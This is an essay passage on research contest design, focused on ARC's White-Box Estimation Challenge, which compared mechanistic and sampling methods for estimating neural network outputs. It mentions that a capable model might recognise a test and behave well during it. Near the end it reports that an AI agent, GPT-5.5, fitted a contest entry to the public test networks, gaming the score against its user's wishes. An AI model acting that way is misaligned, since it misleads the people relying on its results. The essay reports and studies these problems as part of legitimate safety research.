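Sharing information speeds up improvement but reduces independent search. Innovation Growth Lab, summarising Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment for policymakers, suggests sharing work in progress when an effective solution is already known and waiting until the end to share when no such solution is known.

The reliability of early results also matters. In the genomics contest, software measured speed and accuracy during the contest, so people who copied the leader were copying something that worked. Suppose everyone switches to whichever family of approaches is ahead after a week. They will rarely abandon a better one if the early leader is the best family 90 percent of the time, but they usually will if it is the best only 40 percent of the time.

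Sharing is also more useful when people can reuse part of an entry. A programmer can take a working program and replace its slowest step. If one step is wrong in a conceptual proposal, such as an argument for why a training method would produce an honest AI model, there may be nothing left to reuse except parts such as clear definitions and well-described failures. Sharing these might not draw people to a single solution.

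Most of this evidence comes from tasks where a new attempt takes anywhere from minutes to a few days. A logo designer who receives a bad rating can submit an entirely different logo the next day, but someone who has spent two months on a theoretical idea can't switch so easily. Feedback halfway through a long research contest might therefore change fewer approaches than the logo studies suggest, while an example or comment published before people start could influence nearly everyone.

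In conceptual research, feedback is usually a judge's opinion, because no software can score the work. A logo client's opinion is the right test of a logo, since the client has to use it, but a judge of alignment research is predicting whether an idea will work and may be wrong. If entrants follow that judge's comments, they could all make the same mistake. The logo and genomics studies can't measure this risk, because in those contests the person or program that gave the feedback also defined success.

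Feedback about why an idea fails may have a different effect from feedback about what a judge likes. Designers who got low ratings moved further from their earlier work than those who got high ones. A published counterexample that later entrants must handle, which the ELK rules allowed, could similarly push people away from a popular idea. But if the counterexample has one obvious fix, many entrants will probably submit that fix.

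## What happened when an alignment contest combined a leaderboard with a prize for ideas?

The Alignment Research Center opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026 with the contest platform AIcrowd. Unlike most alignment contests, it had a leaderboard, because software could score every answer. The organisers also offered a separate prize for ideas, since they might learn little from the top-scoring method. Both judging rules applied to the same task and entrants, which makes it possible to see what each encouraged.

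### Predicting a network without running it

Entrants received the weights of a neural network and had to predict the average output of each neuron in its last layer. Each neuron multiplied its inputs by its weights, added the results, and output the sum, or zero if the sum was negative. The Phase 1 networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons. They were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs were random numbers from a bell curve.

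Sampling estimates a network's average output by running it on many random inputs and averaging the results. A "mechanistic" method instead works out the average from the weights. This is easy for a single neuron with two inputs and weights of 3 and 4. The weighted sum follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. Sampling 100 inputs would typically miss this figure by about 0.29, and 10,000 by about 0.03.

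Deeper layers are much harder because their inputs no longer follow a bell curve and tend to rise and fall together. The organisers' own method, cumulant propagation, carries a summary of these patterns from layer to layer, including each neuron's average, how pairs of neurons vary together, and how lopsided the distribution is. Measuring lopsidedness for every combination of three neurons would take 256³ (about 17 million) numbers per layer, so the method approximates it. The method beat sampling on wide networks with few layers but stopped working well as the number of layers grew.

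The contest limited how much arithmetic an entry could do, and gave a discount for using less:

score = mean squared error × max(0.1, share of the budget used)

A lower score is better. The discount doesn't help a pure sampler, because using half the budget doubles its squared error and leaves its score the same. A mechanistic method with five times the squared error of a full-budget sampler would beat that sampler if it used only a tenth of the budget.

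### What this has to do with alignment

*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple plan for making an AI model safer. Developers build a detector that labels each of the model's outputs as catastrophic or not, search for inputs that set it off, and train the model to produce fewer such outputs. But some failures may be too rare to find. If a model fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random inputs have only about a 1 percent chance of including a failure. A very capable model might also recognise a test and behave well during it.

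A mechanistic estimate could in principle reveal a failure that has never appeared in a sample. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, hopes to use facts about the algorithm a model has learned to infer how often the model would fail, then train it to lower that estimate. Random networks have learned nothing, so they can't deceive anyone, but the organisers are betting that researchers will first find good methods for random networks and can then adapt them to each step of training.

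They also believe that for any process with a random input, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues had conjectured that a mechanistic method can always do strictly better by a certain measure. In December 2026, they reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this holds in several cases they studied, but that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample does not disprove the weaker belief.

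The contest was motivated by rare failures but scored entries on how well they estimated averages, which sampling does much better than finding rare failures. This mismatch was probably hard to avoid. The organisers got their reference answers by sampling, with about 15,000 times as much computing as an entry could use, and even that wouldn't show them how often a one-in-a-trillion failure occurs. They chose averages because they could check them, and this gave sampling, a method they didn't much want, a good chance of winning.

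### Two rules for one task

The prize for ideas was meant to deal with this. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) gives the sums for both phases, and the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) explain what the judges wanted:

| | Score prizes | Algorithmic contribution prize |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 | $10,000 |
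| Phase 2 | $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Who decides | Software, using new networks that no entrant has seen | The Alignment Research Center, at its discretion |
| Methods | Any, including sampling | Preferably mechanistic |
| Less welcome | Nothing, within the rules | Heavy sampling, finely tuned constants, careful performance optimisation, opaque AI-written code |
| Explanation | Winners must release their code | A write-up that lets others reproduce the method |

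The organisers also offered smaller awards, typically $500 to $5,000, for helping other entrants or improving the contest's software.

The prize for ideas depended on the score more than the table suggests. The judges planned to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries and to reward the new mechanistic idea that had improved performance most. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) adds that they expected to review roughly the top ten, possibly more. They might therefore never read about an original mechanistic method that finished 100th in the White-Box Estimation Challenge. ARC Prize's paper awards, by contrast, were open to entries that scored badly.

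This is a sensible way to save reading time and avoid rewarding ideas that only sound good, but it works only if some of the top ten methods are mechanistic. The organisers strongly expected the best methods to be mechanistic, and told entrants so before the contest began.

### Sampling led Phase 1

In the warm-up round, which used eight-layer networks, the best entries appeared to combine variants of the organisers' own mechanistic method with small trained networks. Phase 1 used 32-layer networks, and the best methods there tended to be forms of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

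The fullest account of Phase 1 comes from James Henry, a security engineer who entered as jamesrahenry and finished 133rd of 311 on the public leaderboard. Henry ran the plain versions of both methods on networks of many shapes and found that neither was clearly better at the Phase 1 size of 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. In networks 64 neurons wide, sampling overtook the formulas before 24 layers, while at 1,024 wide the formulas were still competitive at about 48. The choice of network size had therefore made the two methods almost equal, and entrants' improvements to sampling were enough to put it ahead.

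Another entrant tested how much better formulas could improve a mechanistic method that tracks averages and pairwise variation. To find the best score such a method could reach, the entrant replaced its estimates at every layer with the true values, which no real entry could do. That score was still about three times worse than the leader's on the final public leaderboard. Adding the true values of two further statistics for each neuron would have beaten the leader, so mechanistic methods had room to improve, but nobody found a way to compute those statistics accurately enough within the budget.

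The prize for ideas seems to have kept some people working on mechanistic methods. Team Puffi submitted a mechanistic method for that prize, borrowing a technique that cosmologists use, and a different method for the score prizes "just in case we end up among the top" (*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*). Pepper (2026) objected in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* that even clever sampling means running the network many times, the approach the contest had challenged people to beat. Pepper instead trained a neural network to do the mechanistic calculation, using half a million random networks as examples.

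jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, collected the scores, which are multiplied here by 100 million:

| Phase 1 entry | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leader on the final public leaderboard | Not published at the time | 1.8 |
| Team Puffi, for score | Fixed set of inputs, with a correction from formulas | 9.1 |
| Plain sampling, for comparison | Random inputs | 65 |
| Team Puffi, for ideas | Mechanistic, with some fitted constants | 165 |
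| Pepper | Mechanistic, with a trained network | 195 |

Under the score rule alone, Team Puffi would have had no financial reason to submit a method 18 times worse than its other one. This is fairly good evidence that the second prize widened the range of submissions, though it comes from only a few entrants, some of whom might have tried mechanistic methods out of interest. These entries were unlikely to be eligible for the prize, because both scored worse than plain sampling and so were probably outside the top ten.

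Team Puffi's score entry combined the two families of methods. It used formulas to estimate part of the sampling error and subtract it, which lowered the final error by about 18 percent. The formulas were weaker than sampling but improved the result by correcting it, much as weak models improved the Netflix Prize blends.

### Several teams built the same grid

Many of the best sampling entries chose their inputs deliberately instead of at random. Doubling every input to one of these networks doubles every output, so only the direction of the input matters. An entrant can therefore choose directions that cover the possibilities evenly. *Fixed grid of directions instead of random sampling* explains this idea for readers who don't know the mathematics behind it.

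Four teams built the same set of 66,048 directions, known as a Kerdock design. It has 129 groups of 256 directions, plus the opposite of each direction. The directions within a group are all at right angles to each other. Any two directions from different groups are at about 86 or 94 degrees, so measuring along one group repeats little of what was measured along another. The design's expected error is about a third lower than that of the same number of random directions in opposite pairs.

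This looks like strong convergence, and there is a good explanation. One of the four teams proved that, for an idealised, very wide network, no other fixed set of up to 66,048 directions could improve on this design's expected error by more than about 0.02 percent, even with different positive weights on the directions. Anyone who searched hard enough for the best fixed directions would therefore end up at or near this design, regardless of their background or what else they had read.

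Some entrants also borrowed from one another. One team had published an efficient way to skip neurons that almost never fire, and at least two other teams openly built on it. One of those teams combined it with a close relative of the Kerdock design and achieved the lowest error, before the discount, of any entry published by then. The prize for ideas encouraged entrants to write up their methods, which let others combine them.

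The leader's entry is harder to explain. Its error before the discount was about a fifth of the Kerdock entries' error, and it used too little computing to have achieved this by trying more directions. If the score was genuine, the leader had probably found a quite different method, such as a way to weight the directions differently for each network. Two teams had shown that the right weights would reduce the error by about that much, but they couldn't find those weights without already knowing the answer.

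### Who published and who kept quiet

jamesrahenry thinks the two prizes split the field, because a score prize rewards people for keeping a method secret and the other prize rewards them for explaining it. About 20 participants published their findings. One of them looked through 1,405 graded entries and found that 864 had scored better than their own, almost all without any explanation.

The write-ups are therefore a poor guide to the range of approaches, because they leave out most of the contest. They probably make mechanistic methods look more common than they were, since the judges had asked to read about those. They may also make the leading entries look less varied than they were, because the contestants with the most valuable methods had the most to lose by publishing them.

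The write-ups did record much that a leaderboard can't show, including more about failed attempts than sponsors of other contests usually learn. The entrant who tested the limits of better formulas reported ruling out 54 kinds of method. Another listed 69 failed research directions, with the measurements that led to abandoning each one. Pepper found that the most sophisticated part of the trained network had no effect on the network's answers but used 61 percent of its computation.

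### Public test networks and impossible scores

As is usual with leaderboards, people could tune their entries to this one. The software ran every submission on 100 networks but showed entrants scores for only 50 of them, and some entrants submitted hundreds of times to learn the peculiarities of those 50. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question* (2026), an entrant, marius_binner, pointed out a submission that used exactly the same amount of computing on every hidden network but varying amounts on the public ones, which was very unlikely to be chance.

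The organisers replied that only a completely new set of networks would decide the prizes. That keeps people from winning money by tuning their entries to the public networks, but they can still spend time on the wrong problem. The public networks were also unusually easy, and one entrant estimated the chance of drawing such an easy set at 1 in 500. The final ranking could therefore differ from the public one even if nobody tuned on purpose.

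For much of Phase 1, two entries at the top of the leaderboard had scores far better than any published technique could explain. Other participants measured what accuracy was possible and concluded that the scores couldn't be genuine. When the organisers recalculated the leaderboard, both entries disappeared, and one of their authors reappeared in the middle of the rankings with an ordinary score. The organisers had warned from the start that entrants could manipulate the software that counted each entry's computation. One participant found a bug in that software, reported it and declared one of their own best scores invalid.

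These problems affect the range of approaches because an impossible score at the top misleads the other entrants. Entrants spent days trying to work out what method the leaders could be using. Some might have dropped a promising idea because it could never reach a score that turned out to be meaningless.

### A new network for Phase 2

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, and increased the computing budget about eightfold. AIcrowd said publicly that these changes were meant to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The organisers also banned any calculation that their software didn't count, and cut the daily submission limit from 50 to 10.

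The new size worked as intended. A one-person team, 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, was in about tenth place in September with a mechanistic method that scored roughly 200 times better than pure sampling. So the leading family changed twice, although the score still combined accuracy with computing cost:

| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Methods in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | Mechanistic, often with trained networks |
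| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | Sampling |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | Mechanistic, judging by published work |

The specification of the test problem influenced which family of methods won more than the sponsor's stated preference did. In Phase 1, the organisers said they expected and preferred mechanistic methods, but entrants who wanted a good score used sampling. In Phase 2, sampling was no longer worth trying because two numbers in the specification had changed.

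The organisers' decision to change the networks was reasonable, because they wanted better mechanistic methods and had never claimed to be neutral. But it probably reduced the variety of methods. In Phase 1, people had a financial reason to work on both sampling and mechanistic methods, because the score prizes favoured the first and the other prize favoured the second. In Phase 2, all the prizes favoured the same family of methods.

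The published work from Phase 2 fits this pattern. 504aldo started from the organisers' method, which would have used 3.7 times the compute budget at this size, and eventually got it down to a quarter of the budget. Nearly all the accuracy gains came in the first few versions. After that, the team mostly reduced the compute needed for the same calculation, which halved its score again because of the discount. The engineering is impressive, and like the work in the last two years of the Netflix Prize, it refined an idea from the start of the contest.

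504aldo decided that the top places were out of reach and published the code and 25 failed ideas before the phase ended. One person replied that this had helped them when they were stuck. Another counted 13 exact copies of the submission on the leaderboard under other people's names. 504aldo was delighted, and noticed that somebody had since modified the published method to use 7 to 22 percent less compute without losing accuracy.

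The leaders may have been doing something different. Their entries were slightly more accurate than 504aldo's and used about three-fifths as much computing, and 504aldo couldn't find any version of the method that matched them.

Phase 2 closed on 17 October, but no official list of winners for either phase appears to be public, so it isn't yet clear which entries won either prize. AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 finalists on new networks when Phase 2 began, and an entrant later gave 15 November as the date for announcing winners. Until a list is published, the two prizes' winners can't be compared in the way that ARC Prize's score winners and paper winners can.

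### Entries written by AI agents

The organisers encouraged entrants to use AI and described the contest partly as an experiment in what AI could do. Nearly every late write-up from Phase 1 disclosed that AI agents had run most of the experiments under a person's direction. *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the text, while Henry directed the research and reviewed the results. Pepper listed Claude as a co-author. Andrei Bulzan, who wrote an 82-page report, did not edit any code by hand.

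AI lets each person try more approaches. Participants in the genomics contest tried about two each, whereas individual entrants in the alignment contest reported dozens. The alignment entrants counted small variations that the genomics experts might have grouped together, so the real difference is smaller. Cheaper attempts should also make people more selective. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model, cutting the cost of an attempt from $1,000 to $100 would make 50 entrants competing for $100,000 keep trying until they had an idea in the top 5 percent, rather than the top half.

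That model assumes every attempt is an independent draw, which may not be true if everyone asks the same few AI models for ideas. Suppose two entrants each test the first 20 ideas their model suggests, and 15 are the same. Together they have tested 25 different ideas, not 40. Bulzan suggested that AI models might have caused some of the convergence in Phase 1, and warned that agents left to work in a loop tend to get stuck improving one thing.

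The Kerdock design is weak evidence for Bulzan's suggestion, because the design is close to the best of its kind and people could read about it on the forum. The evidence would be stronger if many teams using the same model had made the same unnecessary choice or mistake. Burtch's study of Kaggle also gives some reason for doubt, because it found no significant change in the similarity of people's approaches after ChatGPT came out. But most of the programs in that study were written before AI agents could run a whole series of experiments.

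More likely, AI leads people to test a wider range of ideas but submit a narrower one. An entrant who can test only two ideas may submit an odd one because they have no time to find anything better. But an entrant with AI agents can test 50 against the same score, and will usually discard the same 48 as everyone else. The discarded ideas are then recorded only in write-ups, so a prize for explaining failures is more valuable than it was when each person had few to report.

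Agents can also pursue the score in ways their users don't want. When one participant used a second AI model to check the work, it caught that GPT-5.5 had fitted an entry to the public test networks. The participant then banned the practice that had made this possible.

The rules for the ideas prize deal with AI mainly by asking for honesty and explanations. Entrants have to say how much of the code and text AI wrote, and label any explanation they haven't checked. The judges may skip an entry that makes doubtful claims without such a label. They accept AI-written code if people can understand it. Like the Clay Institute's insistence on understanding, these rules give entrants a reason to prefer a method they can explain to a slightly better one they can't. The organisers admitted they weren't sure that entries written mostly by AI would teach them anything general.

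The contest's organizers should be able to find out more than most sponsors can, because AIcrowd has the code for every graded entry, including those from people who never described their methods. AIcrowd has also promised a report that classifies the submitted methods. Combined with the disclosures about AI use, a classification of all the entries could show whether people who relied on the same model submitted more similar methods than people who didn't.
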